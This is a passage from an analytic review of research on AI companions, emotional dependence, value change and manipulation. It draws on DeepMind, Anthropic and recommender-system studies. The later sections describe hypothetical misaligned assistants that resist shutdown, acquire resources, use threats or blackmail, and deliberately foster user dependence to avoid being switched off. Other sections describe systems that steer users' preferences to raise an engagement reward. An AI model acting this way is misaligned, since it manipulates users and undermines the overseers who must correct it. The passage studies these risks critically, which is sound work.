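There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, people talked with the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for typing. If a pleasant voice fosters dependence partly by keeping people talking, adjusting for time hides some of the effect. Second, the typed version was arguably more human-like in what it wrote, with empathetic responses in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one.

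Another result is harder to reconcile with the 2024 report. Among people who used the chatbot heavily, those given impersonal prompts became more emotionally dependent than those who chose their own topics. Akbulut and colleagues describe dependence as developing through closeness, but few people grow close by discussing an impersonal topic such as the history of technology. Fang and colleagues wonder whether some users come to need a chatbot for advice and decisions instead. The trial also provides little evidence about severe dependence, because average use was about five minutes a day and the average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

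Kirk and colleagues, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, changed the model more directly. They found a direction in the model's internal activity, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. As the model processed text, they added this vector, multiplied by a number λ, to that activity, using five values of λ. A λ of 1 made the model warm and personal, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims about its own life. A λ of −1 made it cold and formal, and a λ of 0 left its behavior unchanged.

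The 2,028 people from the survey then talked with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group of 1,506 had a single conversation and returned a month later.

The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment. On 100-point scales, their users were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of the relationship-avoiding versions, and felt 10 points better understood. The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging at the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones, while the feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern that can also appear in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible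 benefit to psychological or social health.

This is the best evidence so far for the first half of the path, because the researchers controlled how human-like the system was and found that this affected attachment. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions rather than the most human-like ones, which corrects the path in one respect. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like a λ of about 0.28, which is already on the relationship-seeking side.

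The evidence is weaker for the second half of the path, from attachment to harm. Feeling six points sadder is much milder than being unable to leave. The increase came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and many people are a little sad when something they have done every day for a month ends.

### Counting reliance and harm separately

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) address that second half in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. Their taxonomy of relational risks lists behaviours and harms separately. The first list contains 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, by which they mean reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. This is close to emotional dependence as the 2024 report describes it. The second list contains 35 kinds of harm that a relationship with an AI might cause,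 from distress to divorce. Separating the two allows researchers to count how often the behaviours occur alongside harm, whereas earlier work tended not to distinguish them.

Nguyen and colleagues applied both lists to 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from the companion platforms Replika and Character.AI. They had removed histories that consisted only of fictional roleplay. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 histories (63.2%), and at least one harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). At least 60 histories therefore contained signs of reliance but no visible harm.

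The 63.2% is easy to misread because it includes weak signs of reliance, and clearer warning signs were rare. The most widespread behaviour, found in 58 of the 72 histories with any sign of reliance, was treating the AI as a genuine companion. One user was counted for asking a chatbot about its "life as a spy". The most frequent behaviour was telling the AI about one's private life. Only five histories contained a remark that the user had no need to talk to other people, and only one contained a compulsive return to the chatbot. Five histories accounted for 61% of all the messages that showed reliance, so an average across all users would hide these few people.

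The lists of harms and behaviours overlap more than they appear to. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which together make up about a fifth of the harms found, and the list of behaviours includes "emotional dependence". When Nguyen and colleagues report that emotional dependence often occurs together with dependency, they may partly be counting the same thing twice. Transcripts also leave out whatever people don't tell the chatbot, such as that a friend has stopped ringing.

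The individual cases are more informative than the totals, and some match what Akbulut and colleagues predicted two years earlier. One man told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had been unfaithful, and it asked for his name. He was heartbroken and furious that it hadn't listened. A woman felt guilty for not making enough time for her companion and worried that it no longer cared whether she came back, but she had told it that it helped keep her alive. A researcher who coded only her guilt would record a harm, though she might well regard the relationship as the best thing that had happened to her in years.

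### The widower's evenings

The evidence partly clarifies the retired man's case. His relief is probably real. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with a stranger, and more than watching videos or writing a journal. The effect returned each day over a week but didn't build up. In another trial, texting daily with a randomly chosen person helped more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

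Nobody has established whether companion chatbots cause people to see less of each other. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, found that heavier users had smaller social circles. The survey couldn't show whether the chatbot had replaced friends or filled a gap they had left. De Freitas regards the longer studies of this question as important early efforts, but notes that even the strongest lacked a comparison group that didn't use AI.

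Similar relationships with AI companions can turn out differently. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, one woman said her companion reminded her to take her medication and that she now took it more reliably. A man in the same study stopped both his anxiety medication and his therapy after his companion helped him manage stress and suggested activities. He thought the relationship had been really good for him. He may be right, or he may have felt well enough to stop treatment too early, and an interview can't determine which.

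The widower's case is mixed when judged by the four values. He benefits, and nobody is exploiting him as long as the app lets him log off without pressuring him to stay. Whether he is flourishing depends on how much the choir mattered to him. It would help to know whether the companion ever encourages him to go back to it, and what would happen to him if the company closed. One could also ask him, but if he says he no longer cares much for singing, that may not settle the question, because a year of evening conversations could have helped shape his answer.

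## Changes in users' values

If the retired widower really has stopped caring about singing, his values have changed. Neither DeepMind document has a main heading for such a change, and both touch on it only in scattered passages about exclusion, influence, alignment and well-being.

### Belief, behaviour, preference and value

The widower could change in several ways. He might come to believe that the choir's new conductor is dull, a belief that one rehearsal could disprove. He might stay at home because of a bad knee, which would change his behaviour but not his thinking. He might prefer a quiet evening to a cold church hall this winter. Or he might stop thinking that making music with other people is a good way to spend his time. Only this last change is clearly a change in his values, because it affects what he judges to be good and not just what he wants at the moment.

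These changes are hard to separate in practice, partly because each can cause the others. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) distinguishes stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from behaviour, and argues that preferences and behaviour influence each other. For example, a man who stays at home for a year because of a bad knee may come to like staying at home. The paper warns that a law aimed at behaviour could miss systems that shift people's preferences without immediately changing what they do. The paper discusses a draft of the Act, but Article 5 of the final version still requires a distortion of behaviour.

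The 2021 taxonomy's entry on exploiting trust covers influence on what people think about, believe and do, but not on what they value. Elsewhere, Weidinger and colleagues do discuss values, but they worry that values will stop changing.

### Value lock-in

The discussion of changes in users' values comes under exclusionary norms. In the entry's sample dialogue, a user asks what a family is, and the model replies that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. This leaves out single parents and couples without children, among others. The model learned to imitate text that contained the norms of the people who wrote it, so it excluded these families without being told to.

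Weidinger and colleagues suggest a technical reason why a model might also exaggerate a norm. A system can always choose the most likely word instead of choosing at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose 70% of the training sentences about doctors call the doctor "he". A system that chooses at random will write "he" about 70% of the time, but one that always chooses the most likely word will write it every time.

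People then read what the model writes, and may adopt its language in their own writing, which later models learn from. Weidinger and colleagues describe this loop without numbers. To extend the illustration, suppose that 30% of what people read comes from models that always write "he", and the rest from people who write it 70% of the time. The share of "he" in their reading is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%. It stays there if people go on writing as before, but if they start to use "he" as often as they read it, the share reaches about 85% in the next round and keeps rising.

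Value lock-in can happen without this exaggeration. A loop that kept the share at 70% when it would otherwise have fallen would also preserve an old norm. Weidinger and colleagues borrow the phrase "frozen moments" for social arrangements that a technology fixes in place. They note that people used to refer to doctors and lawyers as "he" by default, and that "queer" went from a slur to a word many people use for themselves. A model trained on older text might make changes like these harder.

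Their remedy is to keep training models on newer and broader text. They cite research in which models did worse on text from a different period than their training data. Updating the models helped, but making them larger did not. However, that research measured how well models predict words. Newer text also may not help much against lock-in if its writers have been copying a model.

Weidinger and colleagues label the whole entry "observed", but the evidence they cite is for exclusion rather than lock-in. It includes language software that had to treat every name as "he" or "she" and face recognition that allowed for only two genders. None of it shows that a language model slowed a change in norms.

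Lock-in mainly harms groups, such as people an old norm excludes and the movements trying to change it. But a norm can stay fixed across a society while some individuals' values change. Someone who grew up with a broad idea of family might gradually adopt a narrower one from an assistant they use every day. Weidinger and colleagues mention that people might copy a model's language, but they don't discuss whether people's values would change too.

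### Self-actualisation harms

The 2024 report focuses more on the course of an individual's life. Under self-actualisation harms, Gabriel and colleagues describe several ways an assistant could keep someone from a fulfilling life. It might manipulate users until they lose control over the direction of their lives. Subtle shifts in behaviour might add up to a significant change. People might also leave important decisions to an assistant and come to trust their own judgement less, especially if the assistant is an "expert sycophant" that flatters them convincingly.

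A teacher who writes short stories might ask an assistant each evening how to spend her free hour. If the assistant has learned that she is usually tired, it might suggest something restful. Each suggestion would be sensible, but after two years she might have written nothing and no longer think of herself as a writer. An evaluator who read the conversations one at a time would probably find nothing wrong with any of them.

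It isn't clear that this is a harm. She may be happier, or she may have been losing interest in writing anyway. Gabriel and colleagues write only that such changes "may be viewed as problematic", without saying by whom. Their description also deals mostly with behaviour, control and skills, so readers have to infer that a person's values could change in the process.

### Advice on transformative choices

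Some decisions change a person's values much faster. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by making it, and also changes their preferences and values. Examples include becoming a parent and choosing a career.

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to have a child. The assistant could accurately report how tired and how satisfied parents say they are. But the user would weigh these reports using their present values, while the parents answered using values they may have acquired since having children. For example, someone who now cares most about travel might barely miss it after becoming a parent. It is hard to say which set of values the user should use to decide.

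Gabriel and colleagues cite the philosopher Akhlaghi, who argues that even honest persuasion can be wrong in such cases. Such persuasion respects the person's ability to reason but may violate their "revelatory autonomy", the right to learn who they will become by making the choice themselves. Gabriel and colleagues cautiously conclude that this may affect what advice an assistant can give, how it should present that advice, and whether the user has to ask for it first.

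Akhlaghi's argument seems stronger against an assistant that volunteers its opinion than against one that answers a question. People have always asked friends whether to have children, and those who take their advice still find out who they become. But an assistant advises far more people than a friend does, so even a slight bias in its advice could affect a great many decisions.

### Learning a preference or creating one

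To be useful, an assistant has to learn what its user likes, and that makes steering difficult to detect. *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes this problem, which Gabriel and colleagues take up. Suppose a music app's user clicks on more jazz every month. The app may have detected a taste the user already had. The user may have developed the taste independently, perhaps after a friend took them to a concert. Or the app may have conditioned the user to click on jazz because those clicks raise its score. The record of clicks could look the same in all three cases.

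In slides presenting the paper, Ashton and Franklin trace the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argued that a recommendation algorithm learns to change its environment, the user's mind, in whatever way increases its reward.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of this incentive among the sources here. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more material exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system rewarded for long-term engagement can therefore gain by moving people towards those tastes.

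In an invented example, a system makes 100 suggestions. If it serves the user's present tastes, the user clicks on 60 of them. If it instead uses the first 20 to try to change those tastes, the user clicks on only 40% of those 20 but on 90% of the remaining 80, for a total of 8 + 72 = 80 clicks.

At these rates, steering produces more clicks overall once the system has at least 34 suggestions to make, because the higher rate then has time to make up for the early losses. A system optimized only for the next click would choose a 60% chance over a 40% one. But Carroll and colleagues warn that short-sighted systems can also shift people's tastes in undesirable ways.

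Whether the user has gained depends on which tastes one uses to judge. Suppose that, with their original tastes, the user would have clicked on only 40% of the later suggestions too.

| | Clicks received | Clicks the original tastes would have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Serve present tastes | 60 | 60 |
| Change tastes, then serve the new ones | 80 | 40 |

The system records 20 extra clicks but does worse by 20 when judged by the user's original tastes. Carroll and colleagues note that a system could completely overwrite someone's preferences and still seem to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

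*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) states the problem in general terms. Mathematical models of AI decision-making usually have a single reward function R, which scores each step. The paper replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is a person's current preferences, which the AI can influence. The same step can score well under one value of θ and badly under another, as the later suggestions do in the table. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change in this way.

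### Detecting a shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues also propose a way to check a system before release. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences change. They then use the model to simulate how the same people would respond to a new recommender.

To decide whether a predicted shift is worrying, they compare it with a "safe" one. Their measure is

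D = Σ [r(uₜ) − r(uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)]

Here r(uₜ) is the engagement a chosen item produces under the tastes the system has created, and r(uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ) is what it would have produced under the safe tastes. If the original tastes count as safe, the steering plan in the example has a D of 80 − 40 = 40, and the other plan has a D of zero. A large D is a reason to inspect the system more closely, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

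Carroll and colleagues call using people's original tastes as the baseline "very crude", because tastes also change without any system's influence. They prefer to compare the shift with how tastes would develop under random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender.

In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did so less. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. On the measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting users' tastes.

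The users were simulated too, based on an existing theory of how preferences change, so these results show that the measure can work but not that real platforms steer users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Their method would also penalise harmless changes, such as a listener coming to love opera because an app suggested it.

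An online essay, *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, treats recommender systems as an existing case of the problem. It uses performative power, a measure of a company's ability to use its algorithm to change how a population behaves. A company with a lot of this power can profit by steering people, but changed behaviour doesn't necessarily mean changed values.

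### Preferences that the assistant has shaped

In their chapter on value alignment, Gabriel and colleagues warn that more powerful AI may have an incentive to shape users' goals or values to make them easier to fulfil. They also argue that giving people what they choose isn't enough, partly because preferences can be "adaptive". Philosophers use this term for preferences people form by adjusting to their circumstances, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An assistant that selects which restaurants, jobs or news stories a user hears about controls part of those circumstances.

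The chapter on well-being describes a related measurement problem. After a long relationship, it may be hard to tell whether an assistant has improved a user's life or the user has just adapted to the assistant. The chapter cites a study in which researchers deliberately made a search system worse. People succeeded in their searches as often as they did with the original system because they had learned to work around the faults, so the success rate alone didn't show that the system was worse.

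What counts as damage also depends on what well-being is. On the simplest desire theories, people are well off when they get what they want, so an assistant could make them better off by getting them to want things that are easier to get. More refined versions count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and had time to reflect. On these versions, many cases of steering would not make people better off, but years of using an assistant could also influence what they would want after reflection.

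Objective list theories avoid this difficulty because they hold that some things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people whether or not they want them. But someone has to decide what belongs on the list, and a technology company may not be the best choice. Gabriel and colleagues don't commit to a theory, but they suggest that assistants built to satisfy desires may be easier to direct towards the wrong goals. They also ask developers to be open about their assumptions.

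### Which changes are harms?

Education changes people's values, so not every change in values is a harm. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes in preferences from outright manipulation, though it is difficult to decide which changes are which.

Suppose two people eat meat and see nothing wrong with it. One asks an assistant about farming. It gives her the best arguments on each side, she checks the claims that surprise her, and after a month she becomes a vegetarian. The other never asks, but over a year his assistant praises his sensitivity whenever he orders vegetables and responds coolly when he mentions a burger. He also becomes a vegetarian, and is as convinced as she is that eating meat is wrong.

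If a person's earlier self has to approve a change in values, both changes probably fail, since both people used to think vegetarians were mistaken. This standard protects people from being steered, but it also rejects changes that come from good arguments. Treating a person's original tastes as the safe ones has the same flaw.

One way to repair it is to ask how the earlier self would have wanted to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that users often consent to a system changing their preferences, so blocking every change would be a mistake. They want systems to learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. The woman may have wanted to change her mind if she heard a good argument, and the man probably never wanted flattery to decide his diet.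 But many people have no settled meta-preferences, and a system that can shift preferences may be able to shift meta-preferences too.

If the test is whether the later self approves, both changes pass. This is a serious weakness, because the more completely a system changes someone's values, the more certain that person is to approve. The test becomes more useful if the person first learns how the change came about. If the man were shown a year of his conversations, he might feel used and go back to eating meat. Or he might be annoyed with the assistant but still think that animals suffer on farms, and so have a reason for his diet that doesn't depend on praise.

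A standard based on the quality of the process separates the two cases most clearly. The woman weighed reasons, while the flattery influenced the man without giving him any, much as manipulation does under the 2024 report's definition. Gabriel and colleagues' account of alignment leads to a similar conclusion, since it holds that an assistant should benefit users when they ask for it and in the way they expect. The man neither asked for help with his morals nor expected it.

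But the process standard can't require an argument for every value. Most people got their values from parents and friends, whose approval mattered to them long before they could assess reasons. A friend who shows pleasure when someone orders the vegetables is not obviously doing anything wrong. The assistant is worse because it praises him systematically, he doesn't know about it, and a company may be rewarding it for the result. The standard also wouldn't count it as a harm if a fair process led someone to a terrible conclusion.

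The process standard is still the best of the three, especially when combined with the earlier self's wishes about how to change. It is also the most practical for a developer, who can examine how an assistant talks to people but can't interview a user's past or future self.

### Value judgements in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic has looked for signs of distorted values in ordinary use of its Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

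Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows that the forest matters ecologically, but while talking with an AI is unconsciously pressured to accept that economic needs should override this. The resulting value judgement isn't the person's own, even though their factual beliefs are accurate.

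Anthropic's summary of the research gives a more everyday example. Someone thinking about leaving a job starts to give more weight to titles and pay than to creative fulfilment, which is what they actually care about.

A transcript rarely shows what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. For value judgements, they looked at whether users handed moral questions over to Claude. They rated the potential as mild if a user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on values, moderate if the user regularly treated Claude as the judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user did so systematically, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

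Claude also did the rating. A smaller model first removed conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or that involved malicious users. A larger model then rated the rest and summarised groups of similar conversations, so that researchers could study the patterns without reading private chats. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

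Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. That would be about 48,000 conversations a day for a large chatbot, assuming, as they do, that it handles 100 million daily. Moderate potential was roughly ten times as common. Moderate or severe potential of any kind, including for distorted beliefs and actions, appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those on software development.

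In the typical case, a user asked "am I wrong?" and Claude gave a confident verdict, often about someone who wasn't in the conversation. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Nearly all users had asked for such judgements, and few pushed back. Most of these conversations did not escalate. This looks more like the self-actualisation harm in which people hand over important choices than like manipulation.

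Some of those verdicts may have been correct. A person whose partner hits them may need to hear the word "abusive", and a reply that only helped them explore their own values could leave them in danger. Sharma and colleagues accept that safety comes before empowerment in an acute crisis, but many bad relationships are not emergencies. They also believe people must discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own judgement. By that standard, an assistant that said directly whether eating meat is wrong could look worse than one that avoided the question.

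A language model can have the potential to change a user's values without changing them. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power of doctors, who control which medicines patients can get and much of what they know about their health. That power creates a potential for harm, but patients are harmed only if a doctor uses it against their interests. Similarly, someone who asks Claude "am I wrong?" may get a second opinion and then ignore it.

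The researchers also looked for "actualised" distortion, where the conversation showed signs that it had really happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. The last result is weak evidence that users' values stayed the same, because the main sign the researchers looked for was regret, such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said". People whose values had really changed might not regret it, so the method would miss the man who became a vegetarian through flattery.

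The study also treats each conversation separately, so it can't follow one person over a year. Anthropic suggests adding interviews, tracking users across conversations, and running randomised trials. In a trial, researchers could ask people what they care about before they start using an assistant and again much later.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a value judgement or an action had actually been distorted, so the sample evidently contained some cases of distorted values. It was above average when users had adopted false beliefs. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated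 a more careful answer.

Companies use people's preferences in training, so ratings like these could create the same incentive as the 20 extra clicks. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best. The proportion of disempowering answers was about the same after this selection as before it. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering ones.

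## Harm to individuals, harm to society and catastrophe

The common reading of the two DeepMind documents combines a claim about who suffers from manipulation, dependence and value change with a claim about how bad the damage could get. If a chatbot persuaded half a town to stop trusting its hospital, it would harm the town as well as each patient. The town could recover, whereas an existential catastrophe is harm from which humanity never recovers.

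Both documents describe harms to society as well as to individuals. Neither clearly describes a catastrophe, although the 2024 report comes closer than its reputation suggests.

### The scope of the taxonomy

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that they expected to depend on capabilities several years away, as well as risks that depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. For some of these longer-term risks, they referred readers to AI safety research, including the paper by Kenton and colleagues.

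In the 2022 revision, Weidinger and colleagues covered only the risks of the best language models of the time. They acknowledged that many of these risks overlap with longer-term concerns, but again referred readers to other work on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can).

These exclusions concern timing and capability, not scale, so a disaster that existing models could cause would have been in scope. The 2021 taxonomy even lists writing code for weapon systems among its malicious uses. But the entries on conversational agents, which contain most of the material on manipulation and overreliance, don't describe any harm on the scale of a disaster.

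The "several years away" boundary also moves with time, so a taxonomy written five years later under the same rule would have to cover much of what the first one left out.

### Harms to society in both documents

False output from language models may leave individual users less well informed, but Weidinger and colleagues also warn that it may erode trust in shared information. For example, residents who disagree about whether a bypass is worth the money can still reach a decision if they accept the same traffic count. If they stop trusting any count, even residents who never used a chatbot are worse off. Value lock-in is also a social harm, because a norm that stays fixed affects people who never chose it.

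However, neither of these harms comes from the human-computer interaction area. Apart from the spread of stereotypes, the harms in that area mainly affect the person in the conversation, who trusts the model too much or reveals private information. The common reading of the 2021 taxonomy is therefore fair for manipulation and dependence.

It fits the 2024 report less well. Chapter 9, on influence, pairs harms to individuals with harms to society. An assistant might persuade someone to end a valuable friendship, and assistants that spread misinformation might erase some of a community's cultural knowledge. An assistant might also cause one person to lose control over the course of their life. If assistants heavily shaped public opinion or acted as intermediaries between citizens and their government, whole communities could lose some of their power to decide things for themselves, which the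 chapter calls a loss of collective self-determination.

The chapter describes a weaker democracy, which would be serious but not necessarily permanent. It doesn't estimate how many people an assistant would have to influence, or how strongly, before a community lost its self-determination.

### Manipulation as a form of misalignment

Kenton and colleagues, also at DeepMind, had instead treated manipulation and deception as possible results of misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its designers wanted because the designers specified the task badly.

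Under Kenton and colleagues' working definition, an agent manipulates a person if the person's response benefits the agent and the agent got that response by bypassing the person's deliberation, giving them a faulty mental state, or putting them under pressure. The benefit can be just a better score on whatever the agent's training rewards. Kenton and colleagues also argued that a system that only produces text can do a lot of damage, because it can get people to act for it.

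In the dinner example from the 2021 taxonomy, an agent that asks how the user is feeling may collect private information, which is a problem for the user. If it asks because it has learned through training that moods are a good way to influence people, that is also a problem for anyone who hopes to control such systems, because it has learned to influence the people who are supposed to notice and correct its faults.

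The two papers shared several authors, so the taxonomy's narrower scope probably reflects a division of labour rather than a belief that manipulation could never do greater harm.

The 2024 report connects the two approaches, but mostly in passing. A footnote in Chapter 9 raises the possibility that misaligned systems could manipulate their users, leading to a loss of human control. This is the closest the chapter comes to discussing catastrophe.

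In Chapter 7, on safety, Gabriel and colleagues are more explicit. They distinguish accidents, in which a system does something its designers didn't intend, from misuse and from structural risks, which arise even though the system works as intended. They write that accidents and misuse could affect society on a scale similar to inequality or unemployment caused by automation.

Gabriel and colleagues also explain how an accident could become far worse. An assistant might consider many plans, predict their consequences and carry out the one that scores best on some measure M. Training favours M because it correlates with the training objective O, but the two may match during training and diverge later. They consider this dangerous if M differs a lot from how people would judge the outcome, and if more money, power or energy would allow a much higher score. Such an assistant would tend to acquire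 resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. It might use threats or blackmail to do so.

Gabriel and colleagues describe an extreme case, which they attribute to other writers, in which the assistant kills everyone to remove even a small chance of being switched off. They note that scientists have reached no consensus on existential risk from misaligned AI. They reject the argument that worrying about this risk must distract from immediate harms, and point out that the same technique can address both. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly out of concern about misaligned goals, and companies now use it to reduce harmful output.

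The same reasoning can be applied to emotional dependence, though Chapter 7 doesn't do so. Suppose M is the number of hours people spend talking with the assistant. During testing, the assistant increases M by being helpful. Later, it might gain more hours by making people anxious about leaving, and it would gain none if the company switched it off. Users who couldn't bear to lose the assistant would help it gain hours and avoid being switched off.

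People's dependence on an AI system can limit control over it even if the system isn't scheming. Luka restored its users' old Replika companions after an uproar. That was probably the kinder decision, but a company that needed to withdraw a dangerous assistant could face the same pressure from people who loved it.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Later catalogues also separate the everyday form of these harms from the catastrophic one. The largest is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues introduced in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). Its first version collected 777 risks from 43 frameworks and sorted them by subject into seven domains. It also classified each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after deployment.

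Slattery and colleagues adapted their seven domains, including human-computer interaction, from the 2022 revision of DeepMind's taxonomy. The human-computer interaction domain has two subdomains. The first, overreliance and unsafe use, covers people who see a system as human-like, become emotionally or materially dependent on it, or trust it in ways that others can exploit. The second, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people who hand over important decisions or lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life. It closely resembles the 2024 report's self-actualisation harms.

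Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation belong to a different domain, which covers malicious actors. The ability to persuade and manipulate people on a scale that could cause mass harm belongs to another, which covers the safety of AI systems and also includes weapons development.

This arrangement suits a catalogue, since someone designing a companion app and someone planning for a rogue AI need different lists. But a reader who looks up manipulation in only one of these domains will get a misleading picture of it. Neither classification covers how severe a risk is or how many people it would affect. They also don't show how one risk could lead to another, such as widespread overreliance making mass manipulation easier.

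### From many small influences to a large one

Some critics think a focus on individual users misses something more important, because a few systems advise very many people. A family doctor with strange ideas about diet might share them with thirty patients a day. A large chatbot might hold 100 million conversations a day, the figure Anthropic's researchers assumed.

The number of users matters mainly because the influence is correlated, meaning that people who use the same system tend to get the same mistakes. When people consult many different advisers, some of the advisers' errors cancel out. Suppose each adviser shifts its clients' opinion on some question by a random amount, typically about 5 points up or down on a 100-point scale. If the public is divided equally among k advisers, the typical shift in average opinion is

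5 × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

where ρ is the correlation between one adviser's error and another's. With 10,000 independent advisers, ρ is 0 and average opinion moves by about 0.05 points. With three independent AI systems, it moves by about 2.9 points. If the three systems learned from similar text and so have a correlation of 0.5, it moves by about 4.1.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real limit on experiments. Each adviser has the same typical effect on a client in every version of the example. A trial of one chatbot can estimate that effect but can't show whether other chatbots err in the same direction.

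Human advisers also share mistakes. Doctors all over Europe, for example, bled their patients for centuries. AI systems may still make this problem worse, because one company can use a single update to change the advice that millions of people receive.

An assistant's effect on people's opinions can matter even if the average opinion stays the same. If every assistant flatters its user, a butcher and a vegetarian may both become more certain of their views on eating meat, making people less likely to change their minds.

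Human judgement helps correct flaws in AI systems. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, users complain when a product gets worse, and voters can demand new laws. An assistant that makes people less able to judge its advice weakens these ways of fixing it, while one that only gives bad restaurant tips does not.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, made an early version of this point in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems can fail in unfamiliar situations or on inputs designed to fool them. Dai argues that people probably have similar weaknesses, and that even an AI that is trying to help could trigger them. It might offer irresistible pleasures or produce a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

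Dai's other problem is that, in a world with many AIs, their owners would have a strong incentive to use them to deliberately change other people's values. Doing this looks easier than preventing it. An AI can readily check whether someone has adopted the values it is promoting, so it can learn which methods work. Training an AI to protect people from manipulation is much harder, because someone first has to say how manipulation differs from useful discussion. Philosophers' disagreement about the definition of manipulation may therefore have practical consequences.

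Finally, damage to people's judgement could go unnoticed and be hard to reverse. Unlike someone with food poisoning, someone whose values have shifted may be content with the new ones and so not notice that anything is wrong. If the shift is common enough, few people may remember why anyone thought differently.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the 2021 taxonomy, has described how harms like these could end in catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines manipulation with surveillance, loss of trust, insecurity, economic disruption and violations of rights. Most of these could have been taken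 from an ordinary list of AI harms, such as the 2021 taxonomy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but focuses on institutions. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs spread only if people like them. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want and people have less power to object, even if no AI plans a takeover. Problems in one area can spread to others, as when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law.

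Manipulation and dependence are secondary in that account. They could make people less inclined to resist, but people could lose influence even while thinking clearly. Kasirzadeh's argument relies more directly on the kinds of harm described in the DeepMind documents.

### How strong is the argument?

The measured effects are small. In the trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, eight weeks of covert argument barely moved people's views, and most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades. These effects fall far short of leaving a public unable to correct its mistakes. Supporters of the argument can reply that these experiments did not measure whether people became worse at noticing errors, which is the effect the argument depends on, but that leaves its central step without direct evidence.

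Competition between assistants should help too. Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another, and the more independent systems there are, the more their errors cancel out. In the formula above, 25 independent systems would move average opinion by 1 point. If their correlation were 0.5, they would move it by about 3.6 points, and adding more systems could not bring that below about 3.5. Competition therefore helps only to the extent that the assistants differ, and companies that all train theirs on users' approval may be competing to flatter people.

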